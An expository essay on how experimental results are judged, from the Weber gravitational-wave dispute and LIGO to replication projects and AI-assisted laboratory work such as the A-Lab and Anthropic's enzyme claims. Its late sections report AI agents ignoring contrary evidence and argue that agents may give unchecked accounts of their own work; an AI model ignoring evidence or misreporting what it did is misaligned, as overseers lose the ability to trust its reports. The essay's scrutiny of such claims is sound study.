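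Collins doubts that any one result decided the matter. In interviews between 1972 and 1975, physicists told him that they judged the experiments partly by the experimenters' personality, nationality, university and record of past failures. He thinks physicists finally turned against Weber because of a campaign by a physicist he calls Q, whose group told him that an ordinary negative paper "would have just sunk without trace". Feiten argues in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that the physicists' use of non-scientific criteria does not show that they had no scientific ones.

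### Franklin's strategies

Allan Franklin, a physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of experiment, thinks the physicists did have scientific criteria. He had already collected the arguments that physicists use to defend their results, and he and Slobodan Perović list them in *Experiment in Physics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998).

An experimenter can check that her apparatus reproduces effects she already knows. If a new spectrometer shows the known spectral lines of hydrogen, she has more reason to believe what it shows for a substance she hasn't studied before. Artefacts she expects are just as useful. When chemists had to mix a sample with oil to take its infrared spectrum, they expected to see the oil's spectrum on top of the sample's, and seeing it was evidence that the instrument worked.

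Experimenters can test an observation by intervening in what they observe. If they inject fluid into a cell under a microscope and see it change shape as they expected, this is evidence that the microscope works and that the observation is not an artefact.

Another strategy is to list the plausible sources of error and exclude them one by one. Franklin's example is a claim that the Voyager spacecraft had recorded electrical discharges in Saturn's rings. The scientists argued that faulty telemetry, dust, lightning and the spacecraft's surroundings could not have produced the signals, which both Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 had recorded. Astronomers later traced the signals to lightning storms in Saturn's atmosphere, which the Cassini spacecraft observed in detail. The strategy therefore depends on each exclusion being correct, and the second Voyager could not expose the mistake about lightning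 because it recorded the same storms with the same kind of instrument. Franklin says that none of his strategies guarantees a correct result.

A result is also more credible if a well-supported theory explains how the instrument works, as with electron microscopes and radio telescopes, or if the result agrees with a well-supported theory of the thing observed. In the 1980s two experiments measured the mass of a newly found particle, the W boson, at 81 ± 5 and 80 (+10/−6) GeV, and theory had predicted 82 ± 2.4 GeV. An unrelated background would hardly have produced the predicted value twice. Sometimes the pattern in the data is itself evidence against an artefact. Galileo's crude telescope might have created spots of light beside Jupiter, but not spots that eclipsed one another and obeyed Kepler's laws. Finally, experimenters use statistical arguments. Particle physicists, for example, adopted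 stricter thresholds when they realised they were searching so many graphs that some would show bumps by chance.

Judged by these strategies, Weber's critics had the stronger case. They had exchanged data and programs, tried his algorithm as well as their own, and shown that their bar detectors responded to pulses of known energy. Franklin concludes that physicists made a reasoned judgement, though they followed no formal rule about how many errors should discredit a result. He grants that the case was unusual, because in most experiments nobody disputes that the calibration signal is a fair stand-in for the signal being sought.

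Franklin's *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999) describes Collins as a sceptic about experimental evidence. Collins replied that he had never called the critics irrational or replication impossible. He holds that calibration can end a dispute only if everyone agrees not to question the surrogate signal, in which case the agreement rather than the calibration breaks the circle.

Weber could have rejected the calibration, since Duhem's argument applies to calibrations as much as to any other test, and logic alone never forces anyone to accept one. But he would still have had to explain why gravitational waves rang his bars and not the copies in Munich and Frascati. His critics could test each explanation, as they did with long pulses and stored energy. Drever said at a conference in 1974 that each negative experiment had a loophole, but the experiments differed, so together they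 closed most of the loopholes.

Step 2 of the regress also looks too strong, because physicists can recognise some mistakes without knowing the right output. A program that pairs events which did not coincide is faulty whether or not gravitational waves exist, and so is a comparison of records made four hours apart. Physicists now know that gravitational waves exist, but they still don't accept Weber's results. *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) notes that far more sensitive instruments never detected events as strong as those he claimed.

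Other philosophers take positions in between. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, argues that calibration need not be circular, because it uses a signal other than the one the experimenter is looking for. But it relies on earlier procedures whose assumptions may later need correcting. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, finds that calibration and measurement at the collider are too closely connected to separate as neatly as Franklin does, but denies that this leads to the regress. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) describes the Weber dispute as both social and evidential, since a scientist's credibility can itself be evidence. A physicist who learned that Weber had mixed up two time zones had reason to be more careful with Weber's other results.

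### Agreement between different methods

In 1981, the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking asked whether people really see through a microscope. He considered dense bodies, small dark spots that show up in blood platelets under an electron microscope. The microscope might have produced them, but a fluorescence microscope, which uses light instead of electrons, shows spots in the same arrangement. Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence for two unrelated physical processes to create the same false pattern. It takes theory to say that the processes are unrelated, but that theory concerns light and electrons, and implies nothing about where the spots in a platelet should be.

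The French physicist Jean Perrin had argued in a similar way that molecules exist. In *Les Atomes* (1913) he compared thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance (18 grams of water, for example). They ranged from 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.022 × 10²³.

One of Perrin's own methods used tiny grains of resin suspended in water. The grains thin out with height, as air does, because gravity pulls them down while collisions with water molecules scatter them. If n₁ and n₂ are the concentrations at two levels separated by a height h, then

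N = RT ln(n₁/n₂) / (mgh)

where N is Avogadro's number, R the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, g the acceleration due to gravity, and m the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces. In one series, for every 100 grains at the lowest level Perrin found 47, 23 and 12 at levels 30, 60 and 90 thousandths of a millimetre higher, which gives about 7 × 10²³. He also measured how far single grains wandered in a given time and applied a formula that Einstein had derived in 1905. That gave 6.9 × 10²³. A third method had nothing to do with grains. Radium emits alpha particles, which turn into helium atoms. Physicists counted the particles and measured the volume of helium gas that collected, and so found how many atoms a mole of helium contains, about 6.4 × 10²³.

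Agreement of this kind is good evidence only if the methods do not share an error. Suppose a claim is false, and each method has a probability a of supporting it anyway. Suppose also that there is a probability s of a common fault that would make all the methods support it. If they are otherwise independent, the probability that k methods all agree on the false claim is

s + (1 − s)aᵏ

If three methods each have a 10% chance of misleading experimenters, and they have no fault in common, all three would mislead in 1 of 1,000 cases. If there is also a 2% chance of a shared fault that makes every method mislead, all three would do so in about 21 of 1,000 cases, and adding more methods with the same weakness could not bring that below 20.

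Perrin's two grain methods share a possible source of error, because both require the radius of the grains. But an error in the radius would affect them differently, because N depends on the cube of the radius in the height method and on the radius itself in the wandering method. If Perrin had overestimated the radius by 10 per cent, the height result would have been 25 per cent too low, the wandering result 9 per cent too low and the helium result unchanged, so the results would have disagreed.

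Results that roughly agree can still share a smaller error. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron in the 1910s using charged oil drops in air, and other physicists calculated Avogadro's number from his figure. His value for the viscosity of air was slightly wrong, so his figure for the charge was about 0.6 per cent too low and the values of Avogadro's number calculated from it were too high. Physicists noticed only around 1930, when measurements with X-rays and crystals, which do not involve the viscosity of air, gave a different value.

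Microscopists have also been misled by a shared fault. From the 1950s they saw folded pockets in the membranes of many kinds of bacteria and named them mesosomes. Many laboratories reported them, but most had treated their bacteria with similar chemicals before putting them under the electron microscope. In the 1970s, researchers who froze the bacteria quickly instead of treating them with chemicals saw few mesosomes or none, and biologists came to regard them as artefacts of the chemical treatment. Hacking's argument is sound for the microscopes, but preparing specimens in similar ways can also produce the same error in different laboratories.

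### LIGO in 2015

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors about 3,000 km apart, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. In each detector, laser beams travel along two perpendicular arms, each 4 km long. A gravitational wave lengthens one arm while it shortens the other, which changes how the two beams combine.

On 14 September 2015 both LIGO detectors recorded the same signal, a vibration that rose in pitch for about a fifth of a second before dying away. It reached Livingston 7 milliseconds before Hanford. A wave moving at the speed of light takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between the sites, so the delay was consistent with a gravitational wave. The signal's shape matched what general relativity predicts for two merging black holes of about 36 and 29 times the Sun's mass. At its strongest, the wave changed the difference in length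 between each detector's arms by around 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, several hundred times less than the width of a proton.

The LIGO team used a much more extensive version of Weber's delays to find out how often noise would produce such a match. They shifted one detector's data by more than 10 milliseconds, so that no real wave could appear in both at once, and counted the matches. They repeated this with millions of different shifts. Sixteen days of data gave them the equivalent of 608,000 years in which to count accidental matches, and none was as strong as the signal. They had searched for three classes of signal, so they divided by three and put the false-alarm rate at less than one in 203,000 years. The chance of an accidental match this strong in 16 days was below 2 in 10 million, which corresponds to a significance above 5.1 sigma.

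The team had also tested whether they could recognise a signal. They regularly moved the mirrors to imitate a passing wave and checked that their programs found it. Twice, a few members did this without telling the rest. The team judged the first of these signals, the "Equinox Event" of 2007, too weak to claim. In September 2010 they found the second, nicknamed the Big Dog, which was much stronger and had an estimated false-alarm rate of one in 7,000 years. They spent six months analysing it and wrote a paper announcing a discovery before those members revealed that the signal was fake.

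Collins watched the exercise and thought it supported his view, because the data alone did not settle how strong the evidence was. When the team shifted the data, the Big Dog pulse in one detector sometimes matched random noise in the other, and they argued over whether to count these "little dogs" as accidents. Counting them made the signal look less significant, but leaving them out meant assuming that the pulse was not noise, which was what they were trying to find out. No calculation could decide this, so a false-alarm rate depends on a few judgements of this kind. In 2015 the choice mattered less, because the signal was stronger than every accidental match.

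After the detection, the LIGO team confirmed that nobody had secretly injected a test signal, and considered whether someone could have planted the signal maliciously. In *On the "Direct Detection" of Gravitational Waves*, Elder (2023) quotes a LIGO scientist on how the result differed from earlier evidence, which came from a pair of stars whose orbit shrinks as they lose energy to gravitational waves. Astronomers had only observed the stars, which transmit the waves, and worked out how they behaved, whereas LIGO's scientists had built the receiver and "know exactly how it works". Elder thinks this makes the detection direct, because confidence in it rests mainly on models of an apparatus that the scientists can adjust and test.

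Collins at first took the signal for a false alarm, but within a few days he was convinced that it was real. He did not think this refuted his position. Since 1981 he had held that nobody can prove that facts about nature are social constructions, but that sociologists should explain scientists' beliefs without appealing to their truth. On his account, the community's background assumptions changed in 2015. Physicists can now judge a new detector by whether it finds waves, so the circle is no longer a problem for them. Franklin held that the waves had interacted with the instruments and that the team had observed them directly, however complex the equipment and analysis were.

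The two views conflict less than they seem to. Collins wants to know why nobody in the mainstream doubts this detection when they doubted the earlier ones, and he forbids the answer "because it is real". Physicists can answer him within that rule by citing the false-alarm rate, the 7-millisecond gap and the practice with fake signals. They gained another answer in August 2017, when LIGO and the Virgo detector in Italy recorded a wave from two merging neutron stars. Less than two seconds later, a satellite detected a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky, and telescopes then found a new point of light in a galaxy there. Injected signals, like the pulses Weber's critics used, only imitate a wave, but in 2017 instruments with almost nothing in common with LIGO registered the same event.

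### Replication and unwritten skill

Replication also guards against artefacts. It works best against chance results and faults peculiar to one laboratory, such as OPERA's connector. It does not reveal a fault that the second laboratory copies. A second team that changes more of the procedure can catch more such faults, but is also more likely to leave out something the effect requires.

Collins found that none of the laboratories he studied had built a working laser from written instructions alone. They needed contact with someone who had already done it, and even that did not guarantee success. One physicist, Bob Harrison, had built such a laser before and knew the experts, yet had great trouble getting his next ones to work. The leads to one component had to be very short, for example, and a builder could copy a working layout without knowing that the short leads made it work. Collins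 concluded that the skill passes from one person to another without either quite noticing.

A project to repeat influential cancer experiments, which published its results in 2021, also found that written methods were not enough. Its organisers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. The papers did not describe any of these experiments in enough detail to design a full protocol, so the organisers had to ask the original scientists, some of whom did not help. They completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

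When a replication fails, the original result may have been a fluke or an artefact, the new team may have made a mistake, or the effect may depend on a condition that differed between the two studies. The builder of a faulty laser knows that something is wrong because the beam leaves the concrete intact. A psychologist who finds no effect has no such test. She can narrow the possibilities with Franklin's strategies, such as first showing that her procedure detects an effect nobody doubts. Weber's critics did much the same when they pulsed their bars, which is why their null results were taken seriously.

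The best-known early attempt to measure how often findings replicate was a psychology project published in 2015. Some 270 researchers repeated 100 studies from three journals. Of the 97 studies that had originally reported significant effects, 35 (36 per cent) did so again. On average, the effects were half as large as in the originals. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, the researchers would have expected about 89 successes, so bad luck cannot explain the shortfall. Critics argued that some replications had departed too far from the originals. For example, Stanford students in one original study watched a video about race and university admissions in America, and the replication used the same video with students in Amsterdam. Such differences may account for some of the failures, though the critics did not show that they account for most.

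Later projects also found low rates. In 2025 a network of Brazilian laboratories reported on 47 biomedical experiments, chosen because they used common methods. Between 15 and 45 per cent replicated, depending on which of five criteria one applied. In 2026 Nosek, Errington and their co-authors put the rate for papers in the social and behavioural sciences at about half, judged by statistical significance. The projects sampled different fields, so the three figures do not show a trend. Nor do they give the share of findings that are true, since a true effect can fail to replicate. They do give a reader a rough idea of how much to trust a finding she knows nothing else about. To learn whether a particular failure came from a problem in the original or in the replication, somebody has to compare the two experiments in detail, and may need to visit the laboratories.

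## Empirical results produced with AI systems

In some laboratories, robots now mix, heat and measure samples, while AI models choose what to make next and interpret the results. An empirical result is machine-assisted if an AI system chose, ran, analysed or interpreted part of the work. Readers of such a result still depend on samples and instruments they cannot inspect, and they also depend on software that made some of the judgements.

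### What machines do and what people still do

Automation has gone furthest where people can express the goal as a number that a robot can measure. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs only an enzyme's sequence and a numerical measure of how well the enzyme works. AI models propose variants, and a robotic laboratory makes and tests them. CABBI (2025), a US bioenergy research centre, reports that four rounds in four weeks, with fewer than 500 variants per enzyme, increased one enzyme's activity 16-fold and another's 26-fold. People chose the enzymes and what to measure.

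In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger experiment of this kind. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots prepared and measured them. The best mixture cut the cost of the protein by 40 per cent. People still prepared reagents, loaded the machines and supervised. The companies had shown the saving for only one protein.

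AI models can also design molecules and read instrument files. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed binders, proteins meant to stick to a chosen target, with little human involvement after the first prompt. More than 20 per cent of the designs worked, though the rate ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across the 15 targets. In another test, Claude analysed a laboratory's raw files and put a sample's purity at 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that Anthropic reported these results itself. Both purity analyses used the same files, so a contaminated sample or a faulty instrument would have misled Claude and the chemists equally.

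Research that starts from an open question still takes more human work. Animal cells contain thousands of vaults, hollow protein shells whose function nobody knows. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that bacteria, and viruses that infect bacteria, also have genes for vaults. Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins and helped choose 44 genes, which researchers put into *E. coli*. The team could purify protein from 15 of the genes, and seven of those proteins formed vault-like particles. Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура на бактериален протеин* adds that electron microscopy of frozen samples confirmed the shape of four.

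Claude also made mistakes that people had to correct. It recommended an additive that interfered with getting DNA into the cells, which delayed the team by two weeks. It also skipped a standard step in processing the microscope data, which produced an inaccurate map. Leonard Rome, who co-discovered vaults in 1986 and had recently joined the project as an adviser, found it hard to say how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026).

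### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database that includes calculated stabilities for compounds nobody has made.

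For each target compound, software proposed recipes by comparing the target with 33,343 published procedures. Robots weighed, mixed and heated the powders, then measured the product by X-ray diffraction, and more software identified what it contained. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm used the failures to choose another recipe. For a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first four recipes gave glassy lumps at 1,100 °C and the wrong phosphates at 800 °C. The algorithm identified which pairs of ingredients had reacted too early and tried two new combinations. One of them, heated to 1,000 °C, gave a product that the software estimated to be 75 per cent target.

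People raised the temperature for six of the failed targets and reground the powder by hand for five others, which brought the number of reported compounds to 43.

### How X-rays identify a powder

A crystal consists of repeating layers of atoms. X-rays of wavelength λ that reflect from layers a distance d apart reinforce one another only at angles θ for which

nλ = 2d sin θ

where n is a whole number. The grains of a powder point in every direction, so a detector that sweeps through the angles can record a peak for each spacing in the crystal. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the repeating unit. Their heights depend on which atoms it contains and where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

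Chemists compare the peaks with those calculated for candidate structures. They then adjust the details of the best candidates until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. In the A-Lab, a program that had learned by trial and error did this step. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns from samples of a single compound and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, where it recovered roughly the right proportions. Its training rewarded it only for improving the fit of the structures it was given, so it did not learn to check whether a different structure would fit as well.

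Different crystal structures can sometimes produce nearly identical X-ray diffraction patterns. If a compound contains two metals, their atoms may alternate regularly (an ordered structure) or share the same positions at random (a disordered one). Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the patterns may barely differ between the ordered and disordered versions of a compound containing both.

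Nickel and magnesium are easier to distinguish, because nickel has more than twice as many electrons. One A-Lab target was an ordered oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, whose repeating unit is a cube with sides of about 4.203 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In the predicted structure, layers in which half the metal atoms are nickel alternate with layers in which all are magnesium, so the pattern repeats every 4.203 ångströms. For X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, a common choice, sin θ is 1.54/(2 × 4.203), or 0.183, which makes θ about 10.6°. Instruments record twice this angle, so the peak should be at 21.1°. If the metals are disordered, every layer has the same average composition, so reflections from neighbouring layers cancel at that angle and there is no peak.

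### The argument that nothing was new

The A-Lab's pattern for Mg₃NiO₄ had no peak at 21.1°, as Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, pointed out. They examined all 43 reported compounds and concluded that none had been new when the paper appeared. In 36 of them, the target supposedly made up more than half of the product, and for these they counted four kinds of error:

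| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was very poor, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the database of known structures | 3 |

Some compounds had more than one error, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none. The 24 compounds in the third row are the basis for the claim that two thirds of the successes were probably known disordered materials.

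Leeman and colleagues also identified what the Mg₃NiO₄ powder probably was. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the side of the repeating cube shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. A side of 4.203 is about a quarter of the way along, so about a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. The recipe would give the same proportion if the two oxides simply mixed, and chemists have studied such mixtures for years. The A-Lab team had used a disordered structure in the fit.

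The evidence about a compound of lead, tin and antimony was less decisive. The measured pattern fitted a mixture of tin oxide and a disordered compound known since the 1980s, but the predicted ordered compound would have given almost the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues applied Occam's razor, arguing that there is no need to infer a new compound when known ones explain the data. This is a good reason not to announce a discovery, but it doesn't show that the ordered compound was absent.

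"Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis" traced much of the trouble with the A-Lab's claims of new materials to how the team had decided what was new. A target qualified if the Materials Project marked it as theoretical, meaning it was missing from the main database of known inorganic crystals. But the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and the main database lacks many that chemists already know. An ordered version of a familiar disordered material could therefore pass as new. The software then checked each X-ray diffraction pattern for the target without seriously testing whether known materials could explain the pattern.

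The critics had to extract numbers from the plots in the paper's supplement. Their software could not pick out the dots marking the measurements, so they reconstructed the measurements by adding the plotted fit to the plotted mismatch. They acknowledged that the resulting data were poorer than the originals and did not claim that their own fits were definitive.

### What the correction settles

In 2026, more than two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that they had re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the re-analysis. They confirmed the software's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. They withdrew another compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been included in the training data by mistake. They also explained that by "new" they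 had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

After the correction, the paper no longer claims to report 41 materials new to science. However, the correction notice does not state how many of the 36 were new, if any, so it leaves open whether Leeman and colleagues were right that none was.

Their objection about disorder also remains partly unanswered. The notice says that the platform "came to the correct conclusion" in 36 cases. That could mean that a powder contains a compound with the target's composition and general structure, or that its atoms are also ordered as predicted. On the weaker reading, the software could be right about a compound that Leeman and colleagues call a known disordered one. On the stronger reading, the two groups disagree about many of the same patterns. (The 36 compounds in the correction are not the 36 in the table, which included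 two made with human help and left out seven that were less than half target.)

Re-examining the same X-ray patterns cannot resolve every such disagreement. When X-rays barely distinguish two metals, the pattern may not show whether their atoms are ordered. Resolving those cases would require another technique, such as neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some elements that look alike to X-rays. The re-analysis was also a reproduction from existing data, so it did not test whether the recipes would produce the same compounds again.

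### Anthropic's enzyme system

The A-Lab dispute was mostly about what a powder contained, but a dispute that began in September 2026 was about how an AI system had reached its finding. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an unknown system in DNA databases "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and a row of repeated stretches of DNA. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

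Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* describes a 21-hour search by about 950 Claude agents. The agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20. One agent reported repeats next to one of the enzymes, counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. People then did all the laboratory work.

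The announcement combined the claims that these sequences exist, that they have a function, and that Claude found them unaided.

It is easy to verify that the sequences exist. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes repeating units of about 200 DNA letters, which anyone who has the sequence can look for with a computer. Searching 200,000 enzymes will turn up some odd patterns by chance, but a stretch that long would not repeat by chance.

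It is less clear whether the finding was new. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described such an enzyme in one virus, with a non-coding region beside it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledged that the enzyme was known, but said that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had characterised the same sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but had not published the work. His objection counts against the claim of novelty and is further evidence that the sequences are real.

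Establishing a function requires laboratory evidence. Researchers could purify the enzyme and test whether it copies RNA from the repeats into DNA, or delete parts of the system from a virus and see what changes. Anthropic had not published either kind of result. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic had shown the repeats produce short RNA molecules, first in another group's 2022 data from infected bacteria and then by putting the repeats into *E. coli*. The infection data are better evidence of a function, because bacteria may transcribe foreign DNA even when it does nothing for them. Neither result shows that the enzyme is active, let alone that it can edit genes. Anthropic called the function unknown in its post and still described it that way after an update in late October.

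Rodríguez Mestre objected most strongly to the word "autonomous". He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He suggested that information about his work might have reached the model through training, but told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, "I cannot demonstrate that." He thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists had contributed more knowledge and direction than they acknowledged.

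Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment. In November, Rodríguez Mestre raised a similar suspicion about the vault research, because he had used Claude to write software that models how related proteins assemble into vaults. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its analysis, according to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026).

The company's main evidence of autonomy in the enzyme work is in its technical report, where Yoon and colleagues write that session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They attribute this to signals inside Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, that respond to repeated DNA. If they are right, the model did not simply recall a description of the finding. But its training or instructions could still have made it more likely to look there, and outsiders cannot inspect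 the signals.

To rule out human direction, a reader would need to know the exact prompts, who chose the final 20 candidates, and what those people already knew. Anthropic had not described the exact prompts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the report's six authors were senior molecular biologists. That makes expert guidance plausible but does not show that anyone steered Claude towards this system. To rule out the possibility that Claude learned the answer in training, a reader would need records of its training data, or the same result from a model trained before Rodríguez Mestre shared his files. If another group got the same answer from the same prompt, that would show that the model can find the repeats, but a model trained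 on his thesis could presumably find them too.

### AI agents as experimenters and checkers

AI agents might also help readers check empirical results, but only if the agents respond properly to evidence. Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks in eight fields and studied the records of their reasoning. In 68 per cent of the records the agents ignored evidence, and in only 26 per cent did they revise a belief because evidence had refuted it. The choice of model explained far more of the differences between agents than the software around the model did. An agent that ignores contrary evidence can still reach a correct answer, but the test it ran then gives a reader little reason to believe that answer.

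AI agents have become much better at reproducing published results. Zachary Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave agents the code and data from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, and asked them questions about the results that required getting the code to run. The best agent completed 21 per cent of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78 per cent, which rose to about 95 per cent after the organisers corrected mistakes in the marking.

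Agents did worse without the original code. Giulio Starace and colleagues (2025) asked them to rebuild the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best agent scored 21 per cent of the available marks. On three of the papers, researchers who had doctorates or were working towards them scored 41 per cent after 48 hours, while the best agent scored 27 per cent.

Checking whether an empirical result is sound involves looking for errors as well as reproducing the number. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science and find errors in it. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some let it lead with minimal guidance. Teams without AI and teams with an assistant reproduced results about equally often, but the AI-led teams' success rate was 57 percentage points below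 that of the teams without AI. Teams without AI also found more major errors, on average 0.7 more than the assisted teams and 1.1 more than the AI-led ones. One possible reason is that people with an assistant check less for themselves.

Guijin Son and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21 per cent of the errors, and about 6 per cent of the problems it reported were among the 91. Some of the rest may have been real but unnoticed errors. The models in these two studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may do far better, just as newer models did at running other people's code. But even a perfect reproduction of the A-Lab's analysis would have repeated its mistakes, so readers who want to catch them need AI that is good at finding errors.

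### Cheaper replication or more untested claims

One view is that automation will make experimental results easier to verify because replication will take less work. A robot can make the same compound again overnight, and its instructions have to specify things that a chemist might leave out of a methods section, such as how long to shake the mixture. Staff at another laboratory with similar equipment can run the same instructions without first learning an unwritten skill. The A-Lab processed 2,455 samples in a year and a half, and its equipment failure rate averaged about 4 per cent and generally fell over that time.

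One view is that AI will produce claims faster than anyone can test them. Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted up to 2.2 million stable crystals. At the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need nearly 1,800 years to attempt them all. More laboratories would help, but testing a claim also takes longer than attempting a recipe. The A-Lab reported its compounds after 17 days, and the correction came more than two years later. Claude's agents found the ART repeats in 21 hours, but a month after the announcement nobody had shown what the repeats do.

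Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says that most of the work is in turning an "interesting pattern" into "useful knowledge". Robots don't yet do much of that work in biology. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London thinks they are not close to managing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

How much automation helps to verify an empirical claim depends on what makes the claim hard to verify. If researchers report that a variant makes an enzyme 26 times as active, another laboratory can make the variant and compare its activity with the original's. Cheap robots make that much easier, at least for laboratories that have them. For many of the A-Lab's compounds, the dispute was about how to interpret the powder's diffraction pattern, so making the powder again would not have helped. Repeating the work with the same software could have given the same wrong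 identification every time. To find such an error, somebody has to choose an independent method and decide which alternatives it needs to exclude.

Automation could also make interpretation easier. Software could compare every pattern with disordered versions of the target and with mixtures of known compounds before reporting a success, and Leeman and colleagues called for better tools of this kind. Until such tools are reliable, a laboratory that makes powders faster will mainly produce more patterns whose interpretation chemists dispute. A chemist could check the Mg₃NiO₄ claim without a second robot laboratory, however, because the published graph showed no peak at 21.1°.

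## What a reader needs preserved to assess a machine-assisted result

The evidence that would settle most doubts about an experiment is not in the published paper, though the A-Lab's graph for Mg₃NiO₄ was. A reader may wonder which powder was in the holder, or how many structures the software tried before it chose one. If nobody kept that information, the reader may never be able to settle the doubt. Keeping it helps only up to a point, because a record of an experiment is itself a set of claims about what happened.

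### Taking other people's word

Robert Boyle faced this problem around 1660. His air pump could remove most of the air from a glass globe, which let him watch what happened to a flame or a bird inside. Few people in Europe had such a pump, and few could come to see his. According to *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter by Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, something only one man had witnessed did not count as a matter of fact, so Boyle needed more witnesses. He performed experiments in front of respectable people and named some of them in print. He also wrote detailed reports, with engravings of the pump and accounts of failed trials. Shapin, in *Pump and Circumstance*, calls this "virtual witnessing", because readers who could picture the scene became, in a sense, witnesses too.

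A liar can also supply detail. Wintroub's *The pharmakon of ‘If’* discusses Shapin's later argument that people believed such reports largely because they trusted the honour of the gentlemen who wrote them.

Hardwig (1985) opens *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that scientists are in the same position, and his central example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work it reported. Either only the group knows such a result, or a person can know something by trusting others who have the evidence. Critics reply that someone who relies on an expert usually does have indirect evidence, such as the expert's training and past reliability. That seems right, but past reliability does little to protect against a respected colleague who starts inventing data.

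Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, reported remarkable transistors and superconductors in leading journals between 2000 and 2002. Other physicists caught him only when they compared several papers and noticed that graphs for different devices had identical random noise. A committee then asked for his raw data, but he had deleted nearly all of it. He had kept no proper notebooks, and no working devices remained. The committee still found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined. It cleared his co-authors, who had seen finished graphs, much as his readers had.

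*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) argues that AI agents weaken the social side of this arrangement. A scientist who gives a false account of her work can lose her reputation or her job, but an agent has neither. The people who publish an agent's results still face those risks, but they may not know what the agent did during a run of several days. Mo concludes that software should record an agent's work automatically as it happens.

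### What the record has to hold

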